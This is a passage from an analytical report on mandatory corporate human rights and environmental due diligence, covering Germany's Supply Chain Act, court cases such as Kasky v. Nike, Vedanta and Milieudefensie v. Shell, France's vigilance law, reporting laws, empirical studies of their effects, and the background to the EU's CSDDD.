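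The course of events supports this. In January 2020, the heads of the main business associations told Müller that the government must wait for the second survey before taking further measures. Once the result arrived, they could no longer use that argument. The government also justifies the law on its website CSR in Deutschland by citing the survey as proof that voluntary commitments are not enough, and then referring to the coalition's promise.

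Still, interviews about a single country cannot show what would have happened without the survey. France had legislated without any such target, so a law does not require a missed target first, and the French law gave German campaigners a precedent. In Germany, missing the target was not enough to produce a law. The presidents of four business associations wrote to the CDU/CSU's parliamentary leader in June 2020 to oppose a national law, before they knew the survey result, and the economics ministry was still blocking the bill after the result came out. It also took two ministers from different parties, backed by a large campaign, to insist that the coalition keep its promise.

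The missed target had much less influence on what the law would contain than on whether there would be one. The coalition had promised only "appropriate" legislation, so after July 2020 the opponents could accept that there would be a law and bargain over its content.

### What the law requires and what the coalition bargained away

The Act on Corporate Due Diligence Obligations in Supply Chains took effect on 1 January 2023. It initially covered companies with more than 3,000 employees, and from 2024 those with more than 1,000. These thresholds were a compromise between the economics ministry's 5,000 and the action plan's 500. Megatrends Afrika (2021), a German research project, put the number of companies above the 3,000 threshold at about 600, roughly 8% of the number the voluntary target had covered. The government wanted to avoid excessive bureaucracy and expected large companies to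 pass the new standards on to smaller ones. About half of the companies in the survey's target group had 1,000 employees or fewer, so they fell below even the 2024 threshold.

Companies must set up a system for managing risks to human rights, analyse those risks, and prevent, end or reduce violations. They also have some environmental duties, which Boll, in *German Supply Chain Act makes corporate responsibility mandatory*, considers marginal. Boll works for a foundation close to the SPD and thinks the party got as much as it could.

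Companies must routinely look for risks only in their own business and among their direct suppliers. If a clothing brand buys shirts straight from a factory in a dangerous building, it must include the factory in its risk analysis. If it buys the same shirts through an independent importer, the factory is an indirect supplier, and the brand has to investigate only once it has substantiated information that something is wrong. In the action plan, the government had expected companies to consider their whole value chain, so the binding duty is narrower than the voluntary standard it replaced. It requires the least for distant suppliers, which companies in the survey had often ignored.

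The largest concession was on civil liability. Campaigners and the SPD wanted companies to be liable for damage they caused by neglecting due diligence. The final law creates no such liability, but leaves existing claims under other laws intact. If the factory collapses, injured workers who want to sue the brand still need a legal basis other than a breach of the Act, as they did before 2023.

Unlike France, Germany has a regulator to enforce its law. The Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA) monitors companies and can fine them even if nobody has been harmed. Rödl & Partner's *German Due Diligence Obligations in Supply Chains*, an advisory firm's summary, also lists temporary exclusion from public tenders as a sanction.

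| Feature | The German law as passed in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Duty to disclose | Yes. Companies must document their due diligence and report on it. |
| Duty to act | Yes, for a company's own business and direct suppliers. For indirect suppliers, only when it has substantiated information about a problem. |
| Enforcement by a public authority | Yes. BAFA monitors companies and can impose fines. |
| Civil liability | No new liability. Claims under other laws remain possible. |

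The German law relies on a regulator, BAFA, so its enforcement depends heavily on whichever government is in power. BAFA answers to the economics ministry, which has since told it to handle reported offences "very restrictively", according to Clean Energy Wire.

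## How did courts give legal force to company promises?

The German government can tell its regulator to be lenient with companies, but not its courts. Courts were hearing cases about company promises well before general due diligence laws existed. A voluntary commitment is not enforceable in itself, so claimants had to find another rule the company had broken and use the promise as evidence. They relied on laws against misleading customers, the duty of care in negligence law and, in the Netherlands, a general duty to behave as society expects.

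### Misleading statements: Kasky v. Nike

In the 1990s, subcontractors in China, Vietnam and Indonesia made most of Nike's products. Under a 1993 agreement with them, Nike took responsibility for their compliance with local labour and safety law. From 1996, news reports alleged that the factories paid less than the minimum wage, forced workers into overtime and exposed them to abuse and toxic chemicals. Nike replied in press releases, newspaper advertisements and letters to university presidents that workers earned on average double the local minimum wage and that the factories obeyed local safety rules.

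Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued Nike for false advertising and unfair competition. At the time, California law let anyone bring such a case on the public's behalf, even without a personal loss. Kasky wanted Nike to give up the money it had made through the statements he challenged and to run a campaign correcting them.

The case depended on whether Nike's statements were commercial speech, which the US Constitution protects less than other speech and which states may ban outright if it is misleading. Two lower courts held that Nike had been taking part in a public debate, and dismissed the claim. The California Supreme Court reversed them by four votes to three in *Kasky v. Nike, Inc* (2002). The majority reasoned that Nike was a commercial speaker that had addressed a commercial audience and made factual claims about its own operations to sell its products. A company may still defend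 its labour practices, but when it makes such factual claims, "it must speak truthfully".

No court decided whether Nike's statements were false. Nike had asked for dismissal before trial, so the judges had to assume that Kasky's allegations were true. The case drew about three dozen outside briefs at the US Supreme Court, according to the Cato Institute article *Nike v. Kasky*, but the Court dropped it in 2003 without a ruling. That September, Nike settled by promising $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, a factory-monitoring group. The California ruling still stands, and courts cited it in 2025, according to Syfert's *Kasky v. Nike, Inc*, an entry in a case-law database.

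Kasky's claim worked because Nike had described existing conditions. A promise about the future, such as a pledge to inspect every supplier by 2030, is much harder to prove false at the time the company makes it. A win for Kasky would also have corrected Nike's statements without necessarily changing conditions in the factories.

### Duty of care: Chandler, Vedanta and Okpabi

English courts instead used promises as evidence of who was responsible for safety. People can sue for negligence only if the defendant owed them a duty of care, and a parent company does not owe one merely because it owns the subsidiary that caused the harm.

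David Chandler worked for a subsidiary of the asbestos company Cape from 1959 to 1962, making bricks beside an asbestos factory with open sides. By the time he learned in 2007 that he had asbestosis, the subsidiary no longer existed. The Court of Appeal held in 2012 that Cape itself had owed him a duty of care, even without a public promise, because of what it knew and did. Cape knew more than its subsidiary about the dangers of asbestos, knew that the site was unsafe, and should have foreseen that the subsidiary would rely on its expertise.

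In *Vedanta v. Lungowe*, about 1,800 Zambian villagers claimed that waste from a copper mine had poisoned the streams they used for drinking and farming. The mine belonged to a subsidiary of Vedanta, a British-registered mining group. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court let the villagers sue both companies in England. Lord Briggs explained that a parent company can take on a duty of care by training and supervising its subsidiaries to make them follow group policies, or by claiming in published material to supervise them, even if it doesn't. Vedanta had published a report that described its board's oversight of its subsidiaries and discussed water pollution at this mine.

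*Okpabi v. Shell* involved more than 40,000 people in the Niger Delta who blamed Shell for oil spills. The Court of Appeal dismissed their claim against the parent company, partly because it found that standards Shell applied to all its subsidiaries did not show that it controlled the Nigerian one. The Supreme Court reversed this decision in 2021. It held that group-wide policies can sometimes create a duty, and that the lower courts should not have settled the matter before seeing Shell's internal documents.

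Both Supreme Court rulings established only that the claims were arguable. Vedanta settled in 2020 without admitting liability, according to Botsford's *From soft law to the hard edge of business* (International Bar Association, 2023), so no trial tested whether Vedanta's report had made it responsible. Shell has kept fighting claims by Nigerian communities, arguing that they cannot use alleged systemic failings to hold it liable for damage caused largely by oil thieves, according to Law360's *Shell Blames Nigerian Oil Spills On Criminal Theft Gangs*.

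Other cases also ended in settlements. In 2021 a Dutch court found Shell's Nigerian subsidiary liable to a group of farmers and held that the parent company also owed them a duty of care. Shell settled the following year. The Canadian mining company Nevsun settled a claim over alleged forced labour in Eritrea after losing in Canada's Supreme Court. Settlements can pay claimants years sooner than a judgment would, but they leave other companies unsure how much a published policy commits them to.

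Claimants had a harder task when the company they sued was only a customer. In September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people. The factory's main customer was KiK, a German discount chain with a code of conduct for suppliers. One survivor and three relatives of the dead sued KiK in Dortmund in 2015, asking for €30,000 each. They argued that KiK had enough influence over the factory to share responsibility for fire safety. The court applied Pakistani law, since the fire had happened in Pakistan, and dismissed the case in January 2019 because the claims were too late under that law. It did not rule on whether the code created a duty. KiK had separately agreed in 2016 to pay victims about $5 million, in negotiations that the International Labour Organization helped arrange.

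### A standard of conduct: Milieudefensie v. Shell

Under the Dutch Civil Code, a company acts unlawfully if it violates unwritten rules of proper social conduct, and judges decide what those rules require. Milieudefensie (the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth) and other groups argued that Shell was violating these rules by not cutting its carbon emissions fast enough. The Hague District Court agreed in May 2021.

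The judgment, in the English translation that Milieudefensie published, shows how a non-binding standard can enter the law. The judges accepted that human rights treaties bind states and that the claimants could not invoke them directly against Shell. But they held that the values behind those treaties help define proper conduct, and that the UN Guiding Principles describe what the world expects of companies. The Principles apply to a company's whole value chain, so Shell's responsibility extended to emissions from customers burning its fuel. These made up most of the roughly 85% of Shell's emissions that arose outside its own operations and energy purchases.

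The court ordered Shell to cut net emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by the end of 2030. Shell had to meet this target for its own group and make a serious effort to meet it for suppliers and customers. Shell's website expressed support for the Guiding Principles, but the judges called it "irrelevant" whether Shell had committed itself to them, so a company that had never promised anything could owe the same duty.

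In November 2024, the Hague Court of Appeal (2024) overturned the order but still held that companies like Shell have a duty to limit their emissions, even where no statute requires it. The court again relied partly on the Guiding Principles, and this time it mentioned that Shell had endorsed them. *The Shell ruling*, by the law firm Eubelius, treats that endorsement as important, although the court did not say whether a company that had endorsed nothing would escape the duty.

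The appeal judges could not find a figure to enforce. The 45% cut in emissions was a worldwide average for all sectors, and Shell's mix of products and customers differed from that average. If Shell sold gas to a factory that had been burning coal, Shell's own emissions figures would rise while global emissions might fall. The judges then looked for a percentage specific to oil and gas, but the estimates for oil ranged from about 29% to 52%, even after the claimants recalculated them to a common base year.

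Shell's voluntary target helped its defence on emissions from its own operations and the energy it buys. Shell had pledged to halve these emissions by 2030 from their 2016 level, slightly more than the claimants were asking for, and had already cut them by 31%. The claimants pointed out that Shell had weakened targets before. The court found that this alone did not make Shell likely to miss the 2030 target, so there was no threatened breach to prevent.

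Nollkaemper's *Lessons of a Landmark Lost* cautions against reading the result as a finding that companies have no obligation to cut emissions. Milieudefensie has tried to build on the duty the court recognised by filing a second lawsuit in April 2026, this time over Shell's plans to increase gas production (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Netherlands NGO files lawsuit against Shell over announced plans*, 2026). The Dutch Supreme Court heard the first case in May, where Milieudefensie (2026) argued that judges do have a legal basis for setting a percentage for emission cuts. The judgment is expected in the second or third quarter of 2027, according to Chambers' legal guide *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026).

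### What changed once France had a statute

France's 2017 law had already created a legal duty, so French claimants no longer had to derive one from a company's promise, but they still spent years on procedure. Campaign groups and several local authorities took TotalEnergies to court in 2020 over the climate section of its vigilance plan. A judge declared the claim inadmissible in 2023, an appeal court allowed it to proceed in 2024, and a ruling on the substance came only in 2026.

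La Poste, the French postal group, was the first company to lose on the merits. The union SUD PTT sued it over its vigilance plan after finding undocumented migrants working for subcontractors that delivered its parcels. In December 2023 the Paris court ordered La Poste to draw up a risk map specific enough to show which risks mattered most, assess subcontractors on that basis, consult unions on its system for receiving warnings, and monitor whether its measures worked. The judges refused to prescribe particular measures against illegal employment. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the order in June 2025.

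On 12 March 2026 the cosmetics group Yves Rocher became the first company ordered to pay damages under the law. In 2018 its Turkish subsidiary had dismissed 132 workers soon after a union began recruiting there. *The Yves Rocher Judgment*, by Bright, da Graça Pires and Jouen, explains how the claimants overcame two of the main obstacles in such cases.

The first obstacle was foreign law, under which the KiK claimants had lost. Yves Rocher argued that Turkish law applied because the harm had occurred in Turkey. The court replied that the vigilance law protects a fundamental French interest and governs decisions that parent companies take in France, so it applies even where foreign law normally would.

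The other issue was causation. Yves Rocher's plans for 2017 and 2018 covered risks at suppliers but left out its own subsidiaries. Auditors had warned in 2012, before Yves Rocher bought the Turkish business, that companies in Turkey tended to obstruct unions. Yves Rocher argued that a better plan would at most have improved the chances of preventing the dismissals. The court disagreed and concluded that the company could have stepped in earlier, since after the dismissals it had ordered an audit, changed local management and negotiated a settlement.

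Critics cited by Bright and colleagues say this comes close to presuming that a bad plan caused the harm. The criticism has some merit, because a company that can negotiate after a dispute may not have been able to prevent it. The court also used Yves Rocher's efforts to repair the damage as evidence against the company, which may worry other companies.

The awards were small, totaling €88,000 plus symbolic sums for two campaign groups. Six workers received €8,000 each and their union received €40,000. Of the 81 workers who sued, 72 could not claim because they had accepted a settlement in 2019.

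In the TotalEnergies case, the court ruled on 25 June 2026 that a vigilance plan must also cover emissions from customers burning the company's fuel. Debevoise's *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026) notes that the judges used TotalEnergies' own disclosures to show that it could manage these emissions. The company has six months to revise its plan, and its appeal does not suspend the order. The court refused to order TotalEnergies to reach carbon neutrality by 2050, because the law gives judges no power to set such targets. It also postponed ruling on a separate claim about ecological damage until it has seen the new plan, according to Inside Climate News' *French Oil Major Failed to Fulfill 'Vigilance' Duty on Climate*.

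French and Dutch appeal judges will therefore both hold a company to a duty and may find its procedures inadequate, but they leave numerical targets to legislators or the company. On the scales of Abbott and colleagues, the courts have raised obligation much more than precision.

### Did the lawsuits lead to legislation?

Among these four countries, those with the strongest court rulings were not consistently among the first to pass due diligence laws. This suggests that winning in court did not lead directly to legislation.

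| Country | Main court outcomes | General due diligence law |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Vedanta and Okpabi claims could go ahead (2019 and 2021) | None |
| Netherlands | Courts recognised Shell's duty to limit emissions (2021 and 2024) | None in force |
| Germany | A court dismissed the KiK claim (2019) | Passed in 2021 |
| France | The authorities dropped two complaints about foreign factories (2015) | Passed in 2017 |

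Some rulings came too late to have prompted the laws. The Vedanta ruling came two years after the French law, and the first Shell climate ruling came after the German cabinet had adopted its bill. Failed cases, such as the two dropped complaints in France, were more useful to campaigners, who could present them as evidence of a gap in the law.

Even when a lawsuit exposed a gap in the law, legislators did not always close it. The KiK case had shown how hard it was for foreign workers to get compensation from a German buyer, yet two years later the German parliament passed a law that created no new civil liability. The missed voluntary target explains the timing of that law much better than the lawsuit does. Four countries are too few to show that litigation had no effect, but the evidence suggests it was more likely a contributing factor than the decisive one.

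Litigation can also change what companies want from legislators. While the EU was negotiating the CSDDD, Shirley Pouget of the law firm DLA Piper told Botsford that companies wanted legal certainty and a single set of rules across Europe. A company can learn from a statute what it must do in advance, instead of waiting what may be years for the outcome of a negligence case.

But a company that wants clear rules may also want weak ones. Shell argued before the Dutch Supreme Court that lawmakers, not courts, should set limits on companies (Insurance Journal, *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions*, 2026). On appeal in 2024, it had also pointed out that EU legislators had considered and rejected a requirement for companies to set absolute emissions targets. TotalEnergies argued in Paris that only the rules on sustainability reporting covered climate change. Judges in The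 Hague and Paris rejected the argument that existing legislation sets the limit of a company's duties. A legislature could still set such a limit by statute.

Companies can also relocate. Shell moved its headquarters from The Hague to London after the 2021 judgment. *A legal catastrophe* (Ramsay, 2026) reports that Shell's former chief executive Ben van Beurden later called the ruling "a massive contributing factor" to the move, though not the only one.

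### Does liability teach companies to promise less?

If a company's promises can be used against it in court, its lawyers may advise it to make none. Critics of the Kasky ruling immediately warned of this, and FindLaw's *California's "Creeping Commercial Speech"* argued that the ruling could drive companies out of public debate about their own products. Nike did pull back when it settled the case, announcing that it would not release its 2002 corporate responsibility report and would limit its participation in public events, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Nike settles controversial First Amendment case* (2003).

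The California judges reasoned that the ruling penalises only false or misleading statements about a company's own business, so the public loses nothing if companies stop making them. But the cost of proving a statement true across hundreds of foreign factories can be enough to silence an honest company. Nike withdrew although no court had found that it had misled anyone.

Nike ended its silence in April 2005 by publishing a new responsibility report and the names and locations of more than 700 factories that supplied it. This suggests that pressure from customers and campaigners can outweigh the fear of lawsuits, but the legal risk had also fallen by then. In November 2004, California voters had restricted such suits to people who had themselves lost money or property.

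The English cases create a similar incentive. A parent company that publishes strict safety policies and enforces them gives claimants more support for their case than one that leaves its subsidiaries alone. Under Lord Briggs's reasoning, a company cannot protect itself by advertising supervision that it does not carry out, but it may be safer if it neither supervises nor claims to. Frontier AI developers, some of which already face lawsuits, have the same reason to word their safety frameworks cautiously.

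Promises can also protect a company, as Shell's target did in 2024. That protection depended on a detailed plan and real progress, so a company that doesn't keep its promises is less protected.

The most convincing reply is to make the duty independent of the promise. The Hague District Court did this in 2021 when it held that the Guiding Principles applied whether or not Shell had endorsed them. The French law does it more reliably, because a large company that publishes no plan is already in breach. A company can still write its plan as cautiously as possible, but La Poste lost in court because its plan was too general, and Yves Rocher because its plan was incomplete.

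## Did reporting duties work, and did duties to act work better?

Unlike a lawsuit, a reporting law can reach thousands of companies at once. The best-known reporting laws got many companies to publish statements, but researchers have found little sign that the statements changed how suppliers treat workers. Duties to act seem to have led to more change inside companies, mostly in those that had done least before. Nobody knows how far these duties have reduced harm at suppliers, because hardly anyone has measured it.

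### What the reporting laws demand

| Law | Who must report | What they must publish |
|---|---|---|
| California Transparency in Supply Chains Act (2010) | Retailers and manufacturers that do business in California and have worldwide sales above $100 million | What they do, if anything, about slavery and trafficking in five areas, including audits, supplier certification and training |
| US conflict minerals rule (2012, under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010) | Companies that report to the US securities regulator and need tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold for their products | Whether the minerals came from the Democratic Republic of Congo or its neighbours, and how the company traced them |
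| UK Modern Slavery Act (2015) | Companies with a turnover of at least £36 million that do business in the UK | A yearly statement of the steps they took against slavery, or a statement that they took none |

The American minerals rule requires the most, because a company that suspects its minerals come from the region must investigate their source. But the company may keep buying them whatever it finds. California's act has no direct penalty even for a company that publishes nothing, according to *Domestic politics of corporate accountability legislation* (LeBaron and Rühmkorf, 2019), a study of how the British law came about. The British government can ask a court to make a company publish its statement, but it can't ask the court to make the company do anything about slavery.

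Many companies complied only in form, and others did not comply at all. Birkey and colleagues (2018) examined 105 retailers under California's act and found that compliance was fairly high, but that the statements were more symbolic than substantive. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2015 that about two-thirds of companies reporting under the minerals rule could not tell whether their minerals came from the region. In Britain, an independent review for the government estimated in 2019 that about 40% of the companies covered by the Modern Slavery Act were not complying.

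The minerals rule did affect trade, with some bad results. Some buyers avoided Congolese minerals instead of tracing them, and the Congolese government also suspended mining in the east for about six months from September 2010. Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016) found that infant deaths rose in villages near the affected mines. It is hard to say how much of that rise was due to the American law rather than the suspension, but their study is a rare attempt to measure how a supply-chain law affected people's lives.

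### Slavery and bribery in the same companies

Britain is a useful comparison because it regulated two problems in the same supply chains differently. Under the Bribery Act of 2010, a company commits a crime if someone performing services for it, such as a contractor, pays a bribe for the company's benefit. The company has a defence if it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery, and government guidance lists due diligence among them. The Act doesn't require due diligence, but a company that neglects it risks an unlimited fine.

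In *Steering CSR Through Home State Regulation*, LeBaron and Rühmkorf (2017) compared how 25 of the largest companies on the London stock exchange treated bribery and forced labour. In May 2016 they collected each company's codes of conduct, purchasing terms and sustainability reports. All 25 companies used stricter language about bribery than about forced labour. At 92%, the codes or other supplier documents set stricter requirements on bribery, and 80% reported on bribery more often and in more depth.

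Some companies' written policies treated bribery more firmly or at greater length than forced labour. BP's code stated that the company does not tolerate bribery, but its commitment on human rights, including forced labour, began with "We seek to". The drug maker GlaxoSmithKline prohibited forced labour in a single clause of its purchasing terms, while its bribery rules took up an entire annex, including a glossary. Imperial Brands, a tobacco company that had faced criticism over forced labour in its supply chain, mentioned bribery 12 times in its code and forced labour once, on page 57 of 65.

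Changes over time at the phone company Vodafone suggest that the law was responsible. Its sustainability reports did not mention bribery in 2009 or 2010, but mentioned it three times in 2011, the year the Bribery Act took effect, and 41 times in 2016. Vodafone's general counsel said that the Act had "kickstarted" its compliance work. Mentions of forced labour rose from three to ten after the Modern Slavery Act, but six of the ten were in the statement that the Act required.

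LeBaron and Rühmkorf present their study as an early test of an idea, and it has clear limits. Companies had almost five years to respond to the Bribery Act but only about one to respond to the Modern Slavery Act. The United States had also punished bribery abroad since 1977, so British companies with American business already had a reason to take bribery seriously. The comparison tests the threat of prosecution more than a duty to act. All of the evidence is about documents, so it cannot show whether companies paid fewer bribes, let alone what a similar law would have done about forced labour.

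### From reports to rankings

Reporting laws are meant to work by letting consumers and investors read the reports and punish companies that do too little. Few people will read thousands of corporate statements, so campaign groups compared the companies for them. KnowTheChain, a project that started in 2013 by tracking statements under California's act, later began scoring large technology, food and clothing companies out of 100 on how they deal with forced labour. The Corporate Human Rights Benchmark scores companies on human rights more generally.

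A ranking turns vague statements into a number that investors can use and newspapers can print, and it gives campaigners evidence that voluntary action has failed. *Mandatory human rights due diligence laws in Europe* (Deva, 2023) cites the many zero scores for due diligence in the 2020 benchmark to show that most companies were not taking their responsibilities seriously. In the 2022 edition, 91% of companies did not disclose that they involved workers or communities in designing or running their complaints procedures. European campaign groups used such results to argue that only a minority of companies would improve without a binding law.

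These scores depend heavily on what companies publish. A low score can mean that a company does little or that it does not report what it does. A law that makes companies publish more can raise their scores without changing conditions in factories.

### Why the UK stopped at reporting

British legislators knew of this weakness from the start. The parliamentary committee that examined the draft Modern Slavery Bill in 2014 concluded that voluntary initiatives alone would not be enough. It considered three models: criminal liability like that in the Bribery Act, an addition to the yearly reports that company law already requires, and a separate statement like California's. The committee preferred the company-law option, but parliament adopted the Californian model, the weakest of the three. It then weakened that model further by only suggesting the topics companies should report on, which California's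 law makes mandatory.

*Domestic politics of corporate accountability legislation*, by LeBaron and Rühmkorf, draws on 157 statements of evidence to parliament and interviews with 20 people involved. It found that business was divided. Multinationals that already had to report in California wanted the same rule in Britain, and a coalition that included IKEA and Amazon campaigned for it. "We've taken the California act and we rewrote it," said David Arkless, one of the campaign's leaders. A reporting law would cost these multinationals little extra and help keep criminal liability off the agenda. British manufacturers and industry associations opposed any rule on supply chains as red tape.

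The multinationals also courted campaign groups, and between 2012 and 2014 several large groups, including Anti-Slavery International, endorsed a reporting law. Some saw it as a reasonable first step. One campaign leader admitted that such groups also need to show results, and that "endorsing transparency seemed like the way to do it." Many groups kept asking for tougher terms, but by then the government could point to a proposal that both campaigners and big companies supported.

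LeBaron and Rühmkorf conclude that the business campaign displaced a stronger law. They argue persuasively that the multinationals wanted to avoid such a law, but less persuasively that Britain would otherwise have passed it. Their main evidence is that a committee member remembered the choice as open and that a minister responded politely to all three options. In the summer of 2014, the government's revised bill contained no rule on supply chains, and the multinationals and investors publicly demanded one. Without their demand, Britain might have ended up with no such rule. The duty is still a reporting duty, although ETI notes that a House of Lords committee has reviewed the Act and the changes it needs.

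### What the French law changed inside companies

France's vigilance law has been in force long enough for researchers to compare companies before and after it. Lafarre and Rombouts (2022), in *Towards Mandatory Human Rights Due Diligence*, studied 64 large listed companies that the law covers. They used human rights scores from 0 to 100 that the data provider Refinitiv compiles from company documents, news reports and campaign groups' websites. Because scores were rising elsewhere too, they matched each company with a similar one outside the law and compared the changes:

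effect of the law = change in covered companies − change in matched companies

For example, if covered companies gained 20 points and their matches gained 8, the estimated effect would be 12 points. The method works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. Lafarre and Rombouts therefore chose matches whose scores had been similar to those of the covered companies from 2014 to 2016.

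Scores rose significantly more among the covered companies in most versions of the analysis. The gain came mainly from 24 companies that had scored below the group's average in 2016. By 2018, these had gained over 12 points more than the companies they were matched with. Companies that already scored well changed little. This is consistent with the law mainly forcing laggards to do what others already did voluntarily. Lafarre and Rombouts also suspect that the law demands too little to make the leaders improve.

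Refinitiv's owner, LSEG, later revised many of the scores. Lafarre and Rombouts repeated the analysis with the new data in *Civil liability for lead firms in GVCs* (2026) and again found significant gains, especially among companies that had started with low scores. But they now think the gains are more likely to reflect better procedures, disclosure and internal risk management than a reduction in harm.

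Gerner-Beuerle, Gomtsian and Schuster (2026), in *ESG Ratings and the French Duty of Vigilance Law*, reached a different result. They used scores from S&P Global as well as LSEG, and compared covered companies with French listed companies too small for the law to cover. Several of the covered companies' social and environmental scores fell relative to those of the smaller companies, particularly where the law had increased the risk of being sued. Scores could have fallen without conduct getting worse. The authors suggest that companies may have started publishing more honest information, or may have stopped tailoring their policies to the rating agencies' criteria and concentrated on avoiding lawsuits.

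The choice of comparison group may explain part of the disagreement. Comparing French companies with foreign ones may credit the law with too much, because other changes in France could also have affected French scores. Small French companies experienced those changes too, but the law affects many of them indirectly. SKEMA Publika's *The 2017 French Duty of Vigilance Law* reports interviews with 20 companies, in which even those outside the law described themselves as exposed to it, for instance as suppliers of covered companies. If small companies improved too, using them as the comparison group would hide some of the law's benefit.

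Companies' procedures also seem to have improved unevenly. SKEMA Publika found that the law's vague terms had led companies to write very different plans. *The French duty of vigilance law* (Reinsberg and Steinert, 2025) studied 11,504 French companies and, according to the University of Zurich's *Ethical Supply Chains*, found no negative effect on profit or revenue. This helps the case for such laws, since opponents had predicted heavy losses, but a sceptic could argue that profits didn't suffer because the law barely changed what companies do.

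### Did companies leave risky countries?

A company can reduce its legal risk by improving conditions at a supplier or by dropping the supplier. Dropping it may leave the workers worse off.

The French evidence suggests that the law did not cause companies to withdraw from high-risk markets. Researchers presenting at CEPII, a French centre for research on the world economy, combined official company data with a human rights measure based on an American anti-trafficking law. Companies exposed to high-risk markets were already importing less from them before 2017, and the trend continued. Comparing only imports before and after the law would have made it look responsible for the whole decline.

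Kolev-Schaefer and Neligan's *Data-based results on the effects of the German Supply Chain Act* reports the widely used figure that clothing imports from countries such as Bangladesh and Pakistan fell by more than 20% after the German law took effect. They work at the German Economic Institute, which business associations fund, and they use the figure to argue against the EU's directive. The main problem with the figure is that imports can also fall because shoppers buy fewer clothes or shops have too much stock, and a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate these causes from the law.

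Koetter, Ludolph and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence for a German withdrawal in *The Limits of Local Laws in Global Supply Chains*. They used detailed customs data to observe how importers without a stock market listing, which get less public attention, reacted to a surprise release of information about the law. They report that these importers became 3.5 percentage points less likely to buy a product from countries where the industry making it carried high social or environmental risks. This suggests that some companies cut ties instead of helping suppliers to improve.

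The French and German findings do not necessarily conflict. The German companies were reacting to a law they expected, and unlisted importers may have less influence over a foreign factory than the very large companies the French law covers. A company with little influence over a supplier has more reason to stop buying from it. Neither study followed the workers at the suppliers that lost orders, so neither shows whether those workers found better jobs, worse ones or none.

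### What workers have gained

The evidence that workers have benefited comes mostly from individual cases, such as the La Poste and Yves Rocher rulings in France. In Germany, workers and unions have used the law as leverage. *The impact of due diligence legislation* (Schufft, 2026) collects examples for the campaign groups Germanwatch and Misereor. According to *‘Effective’ German supply chain law under threat from new proposals* (Singsit, 2026), they include truck drivers pursuing unpaid wages and Turkish unions defending their right to organise.

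Such cases show how the law can help, but not how often it does. Campaign groups that support the law chose the examples, and some of these workers might have won without it. Counting complaints or fines would not show how often the law helps either. Complaints can rise because there is more abuse or because more workers know where to complain. A lack of fines can mean that companies behave well or that the regulator is lenient, and Germany's regulator has been ordered to be lenient. Brüggemann (2025), in *Zwei Jahre Lieferkettengesetz*, found some early positive effects of the law but also shortcomings in how the authorities apply it, and warned that the new government planned to limit sanctions to severe violations.

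### Are due diligence laws a mirage?

Surya Deva, a law professor and former member of the UN working group on business and human rights, questions whether these laws help the people they should protect. He argues that due diligence is a process, and that a company can complete every step while the harm continues. The company designs the process, hires the consultants and decides whom to consult. Affected people may not understand a long technical report or be able to afford to lose a day's wages to attend a meeting. In Deva's example, the company behind a steel plant in the Indian state of Odisha held a public consultation and offered compensation, but the project went ahead despite opposition from thousands of farmers.

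Deva also thinks some activities, such as selling tobacco or operating in places where nobody can investigate freely, cannot respect human rights however carefully a company checks them. He wants red lines for these. Where a company itself causes harm, he wants the law to require a result, not just an effort. He warns that companies may otherwise practise "cosmetic compliance" and use their paperwork as a defence in court.

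He scored five national laws from 0 to 3 on each of six conditions: how many rights they cover, how many companies they cover, whether they correct imbalances of power, whether they require outcomes, whether they draw red lines and whether victims can get a remedy. Germany's law scored 8 out of 18, the French, Dutch and Norwegian laws scored 6 each, and Switzerland's scored 3. All five scored 0 on requiring outcomes.

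Deva's scores are less persuasive than the argument behind them. The French and German laws get one point each for remedy, although only the French law lets victims sue for a breach. The Dutch law ties with the French one despite never having entered into force. The scale grades the text of a statute and gives every condition equal weight, so it is a weak guide to which law helps people most.

French courts have partly answered the charge that a duty to follow a process is empty. Deva wrote in early 2023, before La Poste and Yves Rocher lost their cases. In both cases, judges examined whether the company's plan was good enough, and a poor plan had consequences. Lafarre and Rombouts think the La Poste appeal ruling made the law's requirements more concrete. But these cases took years and helped few people, which supports Deva's point about unequal power.

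Requiring results has its own risks. A company held responsible for whatever happens at a supplier has a stronger reason to leave, and some German importers left even under a milder law. A precise requirement can also discourage companies from doing more than the minimum. Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues cite research on an Indian law under which companies must spend at least 2% of their profits on social causes or explain why they haven't. Companies below that level spent more, but those above it cut back towards the minimum, and one study found that total spending fell. The French law lost its fines because it was vague, but that vagueness may protect it from this problem, because companies have no fixed minimum to aim for.

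Deva calls due diligence laws a step in the right direction, but he wants governments to combine them with other measures, such as import bans and strict liability, under which a company must pay for harm even if it was careful. His objection to relying on due diligence alone remains strong, because the best studies of the French law measure scores, imports and profits, and none measures whether fewer people were hurt.

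## Why did the EU make due diligence binding and then cut it back?

Almost none of this evidence existed when the EU began work on its due diligence law. France's law was less than three years old, and no court had interpreted it. The EU adopted its law, the CSDDD, in May 2024. Nine months later the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed cutting it back. The narrower version took effect in March 2026, more than three years before any company has to comply.

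### What companies told the Commission

In 2018 the European Parliament called for an EU-wide duty based on the French law, and the Commission ordered a study. For the resulting *Study on due diligence requirements through the supply chain*, Smit, Bright and colleagues (2020) surveyed 334 businesses and 297 others, including trade associations, unions and campaign groups. Just over a third of the businesses practised due diligence on all their effects on human rights and the environment, and another third did so only in certain areas. Most of those that practised it did not go beyond their direct suppliers.

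These figures are self-reported, so they probably make the businesses look better than they are. In Germany's 2020 survey, where reviewers applied a different test and checked the answers, only about 15% of companies passed.

The study compared four options: leaving the law unchanged, issuing new voluntary guidelines, requiring reports, and requiring due diligence itself. Interviewees from business and elsewhere agreed that companies already had enough voluntary guidance. Critics of reporting requirements thought they were too weak. Almost all interviewees supported a general EU standard in principle.

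Companies had practical reasons to want an EU rule. More and more European countries were considering due diligence laws, so a company operating across Europe could expect several different sets of duties. A single rule would also bind its competitors. It would give the company leverage over suppliers, who can refuse one customer's request more easily than a requirement shared by all their European customers. EU Reporter noted that 70% of the businesses surveyed thought an EU rule could benefit business.

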